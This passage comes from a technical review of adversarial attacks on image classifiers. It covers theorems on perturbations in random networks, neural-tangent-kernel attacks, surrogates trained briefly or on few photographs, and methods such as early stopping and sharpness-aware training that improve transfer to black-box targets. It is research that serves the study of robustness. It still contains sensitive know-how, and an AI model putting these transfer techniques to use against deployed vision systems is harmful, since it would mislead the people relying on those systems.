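For adversarially trained targets, the surrogate's training matters more than its architecture. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained transformer reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained convolutional networks to 23.8%, while those made with ordinary convolutional networks, which belong to the same family as the targets, left it at 46.7%. For ordinary convolutional targets, architecture matters more. Switching from an ordinary transformer surrogate to ordinary convolutional ones lowered the targets' accuracy by about 14 points, and switching from those to adversarially trained convolutional ones lowered it by only another five.

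*Defense That Attacks* offers an explanation based on learned features. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the networks suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on whole parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, while ordinary ones rely more on local texture. Perturbations that disrupt the larger features would then affect any network that has learned those features, whatever its design. The maps are only examples, but the accuracy figures rule out architecture as the only explanation for transfer between adversarially trained networks.

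The 16/255 budget may have spoiled some images for every network, but that would not explain the pattern in the table. Perturbations made on ordinary surrogates had the same budget and left adversarially trained targets with most of their accuracy. Universal perturbations depended on training in a similar way in the Stylized-ImageNet experiment.

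## Theorems about networks with random weights

Training affects which perturbations work, but a network does not need training to be vulnerable. Since 2020, several groups have proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for networks with random weights, and that an attacker can find them easily. These results do not imply that perturbations also transfer before training, as the simplest possible network shows.

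### A linear example

One example is a network with d inputs that computes only the weighted sum in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, f(x) = w·x. It answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Each weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, and the input is scaled to length √d, so that a typical input value has size 1.

The variance of the output is ‖x‖²/d = 1, so the output is usually about 1 in size. The gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, is w. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1/d, so its length is very close to 1. A step of length 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1. If the step moves the output towards zero, it flips the answer of about 68% of such networks, and a step of length 2 flips about 95%.

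These steps are tiny compared with the input, which has length √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388, so a step of length 1 is about 0.26% of the input's length. If a typical brightness value is 128, the step changes it by a third of a level, which is less than the rounding when a camera saves the image.

### From one layer to several

The theorems extend this example to networks with hidden layers and nonlinear activations. Most are about fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer. A layer's width is its number of units.

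Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For a typical input, about half the units in each layer output zero, so their weights drop out of the calculation. If the layers narrow fast enough, the remaining weights still keep the size of the gradient above a fixed minimum everywhere near the input. Gradient descent must then bring the network's output to zero within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient may change direction along the way, so the attack takes many small steps.

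*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for networks with a single hidden layer, even when that layer is very wide. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation.

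| Theorem | Depth | Widths | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also somewhat more than d | Smooth or ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed | Narrowest layer larger than a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
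| Montanari and Wu | Fixed | Any, provided that all widths grow with d | Almost any | One gradient step |

Each theorem fixes an input and holds for most random draws of the weights, once the network is large enough. The proofs contain unspecified constants, so it is hard to tell from them how large the network must be. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks on 100 random inputs each, for many network sizes. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped every output once the width and the input dimension d both exceeded about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger. The average step needed hardly changed as d grew, so it shrank relative to the input, as the theorem predicts.

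Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to length 28, the square root of its number of pixels, 784. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation a few units long. A few units is a larger share of 28 than of 388, but the trained networks were at least roughly as fragile as the theory for random ones suggests.

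Depth is the main restriction. In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the bound on the perturbation's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also proved that a random ReLU network becomes almost constant if its depth grows as a large enough power of d, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu object that such a network gives every input the same answer. They note that if a network gives each answer to a substantial share of inputs, adversarial examples must exist, because almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that covers a substantial share of the surface. But the output of a very deep network may vary so irregularly that a single gradient step fails to find an adversarial example.

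### Why one step is enough

A step along the gradient is reliable only if the gradient stays nearly constant along the step. Bubeck and colleagues show that it does for a random network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The output and the length of the gradient are both about 1, while the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, apart from logarithmic factors. The network therefore behaves almost exactly like the linear example over a step of length 1, though it may behave in a much more complicated way over distances comparable to the length of the input.

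ReLU networks need a different argument because their gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Few units switch during a short step. For an input of 150,528 values, the proof bounds the chance that a given unit switches during a fixed step of length 1 at about 1.3%. Bartlett and colleagues apply similar reasoning layer by layer. Montanari and Wu show that the network needs to be nearly linear only along the gradient, since the attack never leaves that line.

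These proofs confirm that Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples holds for networks with random weights. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* counted breaks in linearity along adversarial directions, and the results suggest that trained networks stay nearly linear only in part.

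Bubeck and colleagues remark that their ReLU theorem also holds for a perturbation direction that doesn't depend on the input, unlike the perturbations described so far. In their network, hidden unit i has weights wᵢ and contributes to the output with sign aᵢ. The gradient is proportional to the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are active for a given input. The fixed direction is the same sum over all units. Since about half the units are active, the two directions have a cosine of about 0.71, so a step along the fixed direction is about 71% as effective as a step along the gradient.

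This result gives a universal perturbation without any training, but a perturbation with a fixed sign can flip only the positive outputs or only the negative ones, because the two need steps in opposite directions. The result also concerns many inputs to a single network, while the universal perturbations found in practice work on other networks as well.

### Why existence is not transfer

Suppose an attacker computes a step on one linear network, with weights w, and applies it to a second, with independently drawn weights w′. The second output changes by the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between w and w′. Two independent random directions in d dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of ±1/√d. For the colour image, a step that changes the first output by 1 changes the second by about 0.0026. This step flips the second network's answer in about 0.08%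 of cases, exactly as often as random noise of the same length.

A larger budget helps only a little. At the usual 10/255, a pattern that changes every value by ten levels has a length of about 30 on this scale, if typical brightness is again 128. It overwhelms the network it was made for, but moves an independent network's output by only about 0.08 and changes its classification in roughly 2.5% of cases. Both networks are highly vulnerable and have the same architecture, yet the pattern transfers no better than noise. In earlier sections, patterns made for one trained classifier fooled others far more often, so the sensitive directions of trained classifiers must have something in common.

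The calculation carries over to deeper fully connected networks. Bartlett and colleagues show in one of their proofs that the gradient of a random ReLU network is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length. Montanari and Wu find nearly the same for other activations in networks with one hidden layer, where the gradient is a random vector with independent normal entries plus a small part that points along the input. Two networks that receive the same image could share this part, but its cosine with each gradient is only about 1/√d, so it adds about 1/d to the agreement between the two gradients.

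### What changes for convolutional networks

The angle calculation depends on layers being fully connected and weights being independent, and neither is true of convolutional networks. In a fully connected first layer, every pixel has its own random weights, so no direction in the space of images is special. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) relies on a weaker symmetry for convolutional layers, under rotations that mix the channels in the same way at every position. In a colour image, these rotations mix only red, green and blue. The gradients of random convolutional networks may therefore favour certain spatial patterns, and two such networks could favour the same ones.

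Even rough agreement between the gradients of two random networks could make a perturbation much more likely to transfer. Suppose the gradients pointed in independent directions within the same 100 dimensions. Their typical cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.0026. A perturbation of length 30 along the first gradient would move the second output by about 3 and flip it about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% without the shared dimensions. It would still be equally likely to push the second network towards either answer, because the random weights of the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. In a classifier with a thousand labels, a push in either direction might change the answer.

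The existence theorems do not settle whether this happens. Daniely proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks, but the proof gives no way to find them. In the general bound, the perturbation shrinks as the number of input channels grows, not as the number of pixels grows. The bound is useless for ordinary images because, even with four channels, the perturbation it allows has a larger norm than the image.

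In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to about the input's length divided by the square root of the number of values in it, counting every channel of every pixel. They also showed that one gradient step is enough. Their theorem assumes a smooth activation (so not ReLU), a fixed depth, wrap-around padding and a fully connected last layer. The number of channels must not grow much from layer to layer, and in every layer, including the input, it must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 by 224 image that logarithm is about 10.8, so a typical first layer, which turns three colour channels into 64, probably breaks both conditions.

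Their proof uses the same separation into waves as Tsuzuku and Sato. It shows that a random convolutional layer with enough channels amplifies all waves by factors between two fixed limits, which agrees with the earlier calculation for random filters. Neither result covers deep networks with ReLUs, so one has to measure how closely the gradients of real convolutional networks agree before training.

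### The neural tangent kernel

Separately trained networks usually share data as well as architecture. The theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) puts both into one formula, at the price of describing only very wide networks. When a training step corrects a network's answer on one image, x′, it also changes the answer on other images, x. The kernel measures how strongly:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′).

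Here ∇_w f(x) lists how much the output for x responds to a small change in each weight. If the outputs for two images depend on the same weights in the same way, Θ is large, and training on one image strongly affects the output for the other.

In an ordinary network, the kernel Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As the layers become infinitely wide, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, both effects vanish, and the architecture determines Θ before training starts. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime, because each weight hardly moves during training.

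Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer in which only the first set of weights learns. Their kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ( 1/2 − θ/2π ) × (x · x′),

where θ is the angle between the two images. For images of length 1, it equals 0.5 if they are identical, about 0.17 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula contains no random weights. After complete training, the average output of such a network over its random starting weights is

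f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X stands for all the training images and Y for their labels, such as +1 for a car and −1 for an aeroplane. The network compares x with every training image and adds up the similarities, with weights that reproduce the training labels exactly.

### An attack without a trained network

Since this formula gives the trained network's output, its gradient gives an attack. For an image x with label y, Tsilivis and Kempe compute

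x̃ = x − y × ε × sign( ∇ₓ f(x) ),

where ε is the budget per pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method applied to the formula instead of a network. They describe the attack as "training-free", because an attacker can compute it without training a surrogate or seeing the target's weights. The attacker does need the target's architecture and its training images with their labels. Finding Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y also amounts to fitting a model to those images, although it takes a matrix calculation instead of many rounds of weight updates. The attack is therefore far from data-free, and it isn't universal either, because each image gets its own perturbation.

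Tsilivis and Kempe tested it on finite networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained from three random seeds on handwritten digits or on cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They used a small learning rate to keep the networks in the lazy regime. Perturbations from the kernel lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed on the networks themselves, and by the end of training both reduced it to 0%. For cars and aeroplanes, the perturbation budget was 8/255. General damage to the images could not explain that result, because a network guessing between two classes would still be right half the time. The budget for digits was 0.3, probably 30% of the brightness range, so that result is weaker evidence.

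The transfer was so good because the networks had similar gradients. The trained networks' gradients closely matched the kernel's throughout training, and networks from different seeds had nearly the same gradients. Before comparing gradients, Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output, the part that depends most directly on its random weights. Even so, the contrast with untrained networks is large, because two independent random networks of this kind would have gradients nearly at right angles. Training on the same data made the gradients similar, even though each weight moved very little.

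In the formula, this agreement needs both the architecture, which fixes Θ, and the data, which supply X and Y. The experiment shows that transfer can be nearly complete without the large changes in weights that people usually associate with learning features. It does not support transfer from architecture alone, because relabelling the same photographs by whether the background was bright would change the perturbations but not the kernel.

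Tsilivis and Kempe also use the eigenvectors of the matrix Θ(X, X) to split the formula into a sum of simpler functions, which they call features. For one photograph of a car, the first five features looked similar under seven kernels, from both fully connected and convolutional architectures. The fourth feature seemed to follow the dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to follow horizontal edges. The first features, which a wide network learns soonest, also tended to be the most robust. Many later ones predicted the label but failed under small perturbations, as the theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts. The similarity across architectures suggests that the data contribute much to these features, but all seven kernels had the same training images, and the visual comparison is informal.

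Architecture does not even determine how vulnerable a network is in this regime. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies very wide, fully connected networks that learn to predict a number from noisy examples. Each network starts as two identical random halves whose outputs cancel, so its initial output is zero everywhere and its random weights create no adversarial examples. If training stops early enough, the network's worst error under small perturbations shrinks as fast as any method allows. With the same kernel, this error grows without limit if training continues until the network fits the noise exactly.

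Networks used in practice usually leave the lazy regime. When Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, its kernel changed substantially in the early epochs and more slowly afterwards, so a kernel computed before training would no longer describe the network accurately. They did not try the training-free attack on this network, and they call for tests on more architectures and datasets. They suggest that the kernel may also explain why attacks transfer between fully connected networks of different depths, since the kernels of these networks have closely related formulas. In their experiments, however, they used each kernel only to attack networks of the same architecture.

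## Surrogates with little or no training

The most direct test of the architectural explanation would be to compute a universal perturbation on an untrained surrogate and try it on a trained target. No one seems to have published this experiment. Searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this research first appears, find none, although one could be in an appendix or a journal that such searches miss. This gap is surprising because the experiment would take few resources, since GD-UAP could run on an untrained network and trained targets are free to download. It would need well-scaled random weights, and several random networks because each network may respond most strongly to different frequencies.

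The kernel attack of Tsilivis and Kempe comes close, but it needs every training image and its label. The remaining evidence comes from surrogates trained for a single step, on a few images, or with fewer passes through the data than usual. Almost all of it concerns image-specific perturbations, not universal ones.

### Two networks after a single step

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, followed pairs of networks through the first steps of training, where each step updates the weights once using one batch of images. In the main experiment, two deep, fully connected networks learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They started from different random weights and trained on different batches of 128 images. After each step, BenShmuel computed each network's adversarial direction for about 100 test images and measured the angle between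 the two networks' directions.

Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as the theory of random fully connected networks predicts. After one step, it was below 40 degrees. Both networks still had an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, and one began to improve only at step 3 and the other at step 10. Such a small angle can't be due to chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and when BenShmuel drew 100,000 pairs of random directions in that many dimensions, the smallest angle was 85.3 degrees.

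BenShmuel found the same effect in pairs of a shallow and a deep network, in convolutional networks, in ResNet-18, and in VGG-11 networks trained to tell goldfish from white sharks in batches of only 16 ImageNet photographs. BenShmuel graphs the results for these pairs but doesn't give exact angles.

The existence theorems do not settle whether the gradients of convolutional networks already agree before training. According to BenShmuel, the directions of untrained networks tend to be perpendicular, based on experiments that include convolutional pairs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that convolution alone aligns the gradients. An angle of 84 degrees looks much like 90 on a graph, but its cosine is 0.1, which in the earlier calculation raised the share of flipped answers from 2.5% to about 40%. Two networks can also be sensitive to the same stripes and still have perpendicular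 gradients, because a wave is perpendicular to a copy of itself shifted by a quarter of a period.

The directions of the two networks sometimes pointed in opposite ways, and BenShmuel reports any angle a above 90 degrees as 180 − a, so a reported 40 degrees may be 140. At 40 degrees, a small perturbation that raises the first network's loss also raises the second's, but at 140 degrees it lowers the second's loss and makes the correct answer more likely. This folding does not explain the alignment, since it would lower the average angle between unrelated directions by less than a degree. But readers cannot tell from the folded angles how often the perturbations would raise the second network's loss and how often they would lower it.

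BenShmuel reports angles but no fooling rates, and an angle does not measure how often a perturbation fools a network. Fooling rates would mean little, though, for networks whose predictions are still close to chance. Each comparison also uses two networks at the same stage of training, so the experiment does not show that a surrogate with one step of training can fool a fully trained target.

### Why the first updates agree

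BenShmuel traces the alignment to the first layer. Each unit in this layer has one weight for every input value, so its weights form a vector the size of an image. BenShmuel trained pairs of fully connected networks for one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, on different batches of 30 images. The changes to the weight vectors of two units were on average 73 to 75 degrees apart when the units were in the same network, and 74 to 76 degrees apart when they were in different networks. Unrelated vectors would be about 89 degrees apart. The changes were therefore almost as closely aligned between networks as within one.

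A short calculation, which is not BenShmuel's, suggests why. It uses a network with one hidden ReLU layer, in which unit i has weights wᵢ and contributes to the output with weight aᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, one step of SGD with learning rate η changes the unit's weights by

Δwᵢ = η × aᵢ × Σ r_b x_b.

The sum is over the images x_b in the batch that activate the unit, and r_b is the correction to the output for x_b, positive for a cat and negative for a dog. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of photographs. Photographs share crude features, such as neighbouring pixels that are mostly alike, so weighted sums of different photographs will often resemble one another too.

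The gradient of the network's output is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units. The terms from the random starting weights have random signs and largely cancel. The updates contribute aᵢΔwᵢ, in which aᵢ appears squared, so these terms have the same sign and add up. Modest agreement between single units can therefore become strong agreement between whole networks.

The common direction may have nothing to do with cats or dogs. Suppose a batch contains 70 cats and 58 dogs, r_b is +½ for a cat and −½ for a dog, and the average cat and dog photographs are almost the same image, m. If a unit is active for all of them, the sum is about 35m − 29m = 6m. The network has mainly learned to predict "cat" more often, because cats were more common in the batch. A second network whose batch contained 70 dogs and 58 cats would get −6m. This would explain why accuracy stays at 50% and why some pairs of directions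 are opposed. This explanation assumes that pixel values are not centred on zero. If they are, the agreement must come from other regularities, such as broad areas of light and dark.

The calculation also suggests that these early perturbations may be nearly universal. BenShmuel computed a separate direction for each test image, but m is the same for every image, so a single fixed pattern might have worked almost as well. In a test with a learning rate large enough for the updates to outweigh the starting weights, the adversarial directions for 100 images were on average 66 to 73 degrees from the first-layer weight vectors, which is consistent with near-universality but does not prove it.

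Most of BenShmuel's experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. SGD changes a weight by η × g, where g is the weight's gradient. Adam divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step, this estimate is simply the size of g, so the change is

Δw = −η × g / |g|,

which is η in one direction or the other, however small the gradient. If η is 0.01 and g is 0.001, SGD moves the weight by 0.00001 and Adam moves it by 0.01. One common scheme draws the starting weights of a layer with 3,072 inputs from between −0.018 and 0.018, so a single Adam step can be as large as a typical starting weight. The common direction then makes up much of the first layer at once. With SGD, BenShmuel found a smaller effect that needed a higher learning rate.

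Early alignment therefore depends partly on the experimenter's training settings. BenShmuel warns that it can distort studies of transfer, especially when the surrogate and target have similar settings. In one comparison, pairs of convolutional networks learned to tell aeroplanes from cars with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. At the end of training, the two rates gave similar accuracy but very different angles. BenShmuel suggests that the alignment from the first steps had persisted. This is possible, but the learning rate affects all of training, so the comparison does not isolate the first steps.

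### Surrogates trained on a thousand photographs

In 2020, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi reported that a network can learn good early layers from very few images if the training program varies them heavily, for example by cropping and recolouring them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this finding to build an attack in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained their surrogate, a shortened ResNet-18, from random weights for 500 passes through 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. It labelled 96.4% of those photographs correctly but only 2.4% of others, compared with 63.2% for a surrogate trained on 1.2 million photographs.

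Sun and colleagues attacked this surrogate in three ways, all image-specific. The first is the usual attack, which changes the photograph so that the network's output is wrong. The second picks a guide image from another class and changes the photograph until its first-layer features resemble the guide's.

Their full method also allows for the difference between the surrogate's first layer and the target's. Let W be the weights of the surrogate's first layer, and suppose that the target's are W + WA for some unknown matrix A. For an image x,

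(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax).

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as disturbing the image. In each round, the program searches for the small disturbances that push the photograph's features furthest from the guide's. It then changes the photograph to bring the two sets of features together despite those disturbances.

The table gives the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks on 1,000 altered photographs, so lower figures mean better transfer. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range, or 25.5/255.

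| Surrogate's training data | Part attacked | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.99% | 66.99% |
| 1,000 photographs | Output | 50.31% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 photographs | First layer | 26.69% | 47.58% |
| 1,000 photographs | First layer, full method | 17.37% | 42.61% |
| All of ImageNet | Output | 14.25% | 23.69% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of surrogate, so the fall from 50.31% to 26.69% comes from the choice of layer. A network that has memorised its training images can still have a first layer useful for an attack. The further fall to 17.37% is harder to attribute, because the full method also measures the distance between features differently.

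The full method comes within about three points of the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet, but only with the basic attack and at the larger budget, 25.5/255. When both attacks vary the image at random to improve transfer, the accuracies are 17.68% and 9.74% respectively. With the basic attack, the gap is 19 points at half the budget and about 19 on CIFAR-10 at the full budget. The full budget is large enough that many crude attacks work. The concentric circles, which need no surrogate, succeeded on 98% of photographs at this budget, though against other networks.

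Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a surrogate with random weights. This baseline matters because the first-layer attack might work without any training. A standard ResNet-18 begins with 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values. Even with random weights, these filters preserve a good deal of information about each patch. The program would therefore have to make the photograph itself more like the guide to match the guide's features, which could be enough to mislead a target.

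The nearest substitute for this baseline is a surrogate trained on the same photographs without the heavy variation. It has the same architecture but probably worse filters. With this surrogate, the full method lowered the targets' accuracy to 35.5%, compared with 17.4% when training included the heavy variation. The effect therefore depends partly on what the filters learn, not only on the architecture. But accuracy still fell by 31 points with the weaker surrogate, and some of that loss might occur with random filters too.

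The surrogate did not need class labels to learn useful filters. When Sun and colleagues trained it to recognise altered versions of the same photograph, the targets' accuracy fell to 18.08%. With a surrogate trained to predict how far a photograph had been rotated, accuracy fell to 20.16%. These results fit the view that generic early filters are enough for much of the transfer at this budget.

The number of photographs affected the results, but not decisively. With 10,000, the attack did as well as with a surrogate trained on the full ImageNet training set. Sun and colleagues report that it still works with 2 or 10, but they show these results only as points on a graph. They also tested a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on STL-10, which has ten classes, using two ImageNet photographs for the attack. The targets' accuracy fell to 15.96%, slightly lower than with the thousand-photograph surrogate.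 However, STL-10's images come from ImageNet, and this surrogate was a larger network trained on more images. The result shows that the surrogate does not need the target's classes, but it is weak evidence about surrogates trained on unrelated images.

The ranking of the surrogates reversed when the targets were adversarially trained. One such ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 55.6% on clean photographs. Attacks made with the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet lowered this only to 48.1%, while attacks made with the surrogate trained on a thousand photographs lowered it to 29.1%. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. An attack on the output may depend on fine, fragile features that adversarial training suppresses, while an attack on the first layer may disturb cruder ones. Checking this would require attacking the first layer of the fully trained surrogate, which their results do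 not include.

### Auto-encoders as surrogates

Auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, can also serve as surrogates trained on a few images. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), Li, Guo and Chen trained some auto-encoders to restore photographs that had been rotated or cut up like a jigsaw puzzle. They trained others to turn each photograph into a different one from the same class, called its prototype. The attack is image-specific and changes a photograph so that the auto-encoder's output moves away from the right prototype. They found that it transferred much better than an attack on an ordinary classifier trained on the same few images.

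They attribute the improvement to less overfitting. A classifier can memorise the label of each of a few photographs, but a network that has to produce a whole image needs to represent edges and colours at every position. Sun and colleagues show that a classifier can also work as a surrogate if the attack ignores its later layers. In their comparison, the auto-encoder attack lowered the average accuracy of the seven targets to 29.3%. It did slightly worse than their plain first-layer attack, even though it requires training 20 auto-encoders for each class. Both results suggest that when a surrogate is trained on few images, the labels mainly damage its later layers and leave its early layers usable.

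### How long to train a surrogate

If later training only made a surrogate more specific, even an attacker with plenty of data should stop early. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tested this with image-specific attacks at a budget of 0.05. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, saved a copy after each epoch and attacked many of the copies. A standard iterative attack on the fully trained ResNet-18 left five target networks with an average accuracy of 18.6%, while the same attack on the best earlier copy left them with 3.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

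The improvement was smaller on ImageNet and depended on the architecture. An undertrained DenseNet-121 lowered the average accuracy of the five targets from 19.1% to 8.7%, but an undertrained MobileNetV2 gave no improvement. The effect was also much weaker for a surrogate trained with Adam.

The best CIFAR-10 copies were undertrained only relative to full training, which took 80 to 89 epochs. They came from between epochs 30 and 35 or between epochs 60 and 65. By epoch 30, a network has been trained on every image 30 times and has learned far more than edge detectors, so these results are not evidence that untrained or barely trained surrogates transfer well.

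Miller and Vosoughi give two reasons for the improvement. First, the surrogates' gradients became more like those of the targets soon after epoch 30. This cannot fully explain the improvement, because the similarity often did not fall much when transfer later became worse. Second, the loss around each photograph was less curved at the best epochs, which would keep the attack from settling on a peak that exists only in the surrogate's loss. MobileNetV2, which gained least from early stopping, had no such dip in curvature.

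Other researchers explained the benefit of early stopping by the order in which networks learn features. On this account, robust features come first and non-robust ones later. The kernel theory gives some support, because the features that a very wide network learns soonest tended to be the most robust. After training for time t with learning rate η, the output of such a network is on average

f_t(x) = Σ (1 − e^(−ηλᵢt)) × fᵢ(x),

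where each fᵢ is one of the features that Tsilivis and Kempe define and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. When a feature with λᵢ = 100 has reached 63% of its final strength, one with λᵢ = 1 has reached only 1%.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested the account on ordinary networks and found that it fails. They used two versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. If networks learn robust features first, a surrogate trained on the robust version should transfer steadily worse as training continues, and one trained on the non-robust version should transfer better. Instead, both transferred best around epochs 50 and 100 and became worse afterwards. Early stopping also helped whether the target was trained on robust or non-robust images. The test depends on how well the two versions separate robust from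 non-robust features.

The peaks came just after the learning rate dropped. When Gubri and colleagues moved the drop to epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, and when they kept the learning rate constant, there was no peak. The best time to stop therefore depends more on the training schedule than on any fixed order in which the network learns features.

They then looked for a way to avoid the later decline. When the learning rate dropped, the loss became less sharp, meaning that it rose less steeply when the weights shifted slightly. The sharpness slowly returned as training went on. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) counters this. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance to a point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only a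 little.

The table gives average success rates on ten targets for image-specific attacks on a ResNet-50 at 4/255. Higher figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate's training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary SGD | 17.81% | 56.06% |
| Stopped early, ordinary SGD | 19.97% | 70.16% |
| Full, SAM with a wide neighbourhood | 48.75% | 85.50% |
| Full, best variant of SAM | 53.14% | 85.72% |

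Miller and Vosoughi were right that ordinary training goes on too long for good transfer, but a fully trained surrogate can transfer best of all if its training avoids sharp regions. Such a surrogate need not be a more accurate classifier. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with wide-neighbourhood SAM had an accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training.

The improvement was mostly limited to convolutional targets. In an earlier version of the paper, Gubri and colleagues reported that wide-neighbourhood SAM raised the success rate on a separately trained ResNet-50 from 44.5% to 85.7%, but on the vision transformer ViT-B only from 1.8% to 4.0%. A surrogate trained on very slightly perturbed images reached 17.4% on the transformer. Both surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the way they were trained made a large difference to transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

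Stronger adversarial training can make a surrogate less effective against ordinary models. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared robust and ordinary surrogates across several attacks. The ordinary surrogates' success rates were 35 percentage points higher on average against an ordinary ResNet-50, but about 6 points lower against robust targets. One of the attacks used a universal perturbation, which misled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 7.1% of images when made with an ordinary surrogate and on 0.7% when made with a robust one. Both rates are low, but they suggest that a universal perturbation's transfer also depends on how the surrogate was trained.

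*RaPA* (2025) gives another reason why fully trained surrogates can be too specific. It found that perturbations from existing attacks depend heavily on a tiny share of the surrogate's weights, which are arranged differently in other networks. At each step of the attack, RaPA therefore updates the perturbation on several copies of the surrogate, each with a random selection of weights removed. This improved targeted, image-specific attacks. Removing part of what a surrogate has learned can thus help transfer, as long as most of the training remains.

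### Separating architecture, image statistics and early filters

BenShmuel's pairs of fully connected networks separate the effect of architecture from that of data most clearly. Their architecture did not change during the first training step, so the alignment must have come from the update. One step is too little to form edge detectors, so the likely source is crude statistics of the photographs. For convolutional networks, the angles measured before training are not precise enough to rule out a smaller contribution from architecture.

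The surrogates of Sun and colleagues could use both crude statistics and early filters. Training them on phase-scrambled photographs, which have lost their edges, could separate the effects of the two. If the first-layer attack still worked equally well, it would not need edge detectors. Adding a surrogate with random weights would show how much of the effect needs no data.

Early filters may be less useful for universal perturbations than for image-specific ones, because a fixed pattern can only add the same false edges to every photograph, while an attack on one photograph can also weaken the edges already there. When Hashemi and colleagues trained a generator only to excite the first layer, its universal patterns did no better than noise. TRM-UAP uses 30% or more of the layers. Those attacks had a budget of 10/255, less than half the budget at which the thousand-photograph surrogate did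 so well. Running GD-UAP on copies of one network saved before training, after the first step, after a few hundred steps and at the end would show how much each stage of training adds to the fooling rate on the same trained target.

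## Perturbations that carry over to a different task

A cross-task experiment uses a fully trained surrogate and a target that performs a different task. The target may be a detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, or a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. If a perturbation made for one task also misleads a network that performs another, a shared list of classes cannot be the whole reason. Other possible reasons are similar lower-level features, a similar structure or general damage to the photograph.

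Papers on this subject make three claims that are easy to confuse. Some show that one method works on several tasks if it makes a new perturbation for each network, as GD-UAP does for segmentation and depth. Others show that a perturbation made for one photograph on one network also causes errors in a network built for a different task. The rarest claim combines universality with cross-task transfer, in that a single fixed perturbation made for one task works on many photographs against a network built for another.

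In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) applied a universal method to a new task, segmentation. They used photographs of streets to make fixed patterns for the segmentation network FCN-8s. One pattern made the network return nearly the same street scene whatever the photograph showed. Another removed the pedestrians from the network's output and left most of the rest unchanged. These results show how much a fixed pattern can control a segmentation network, but not whether a pattern made for one task works on another.

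### Between detection and segmentation

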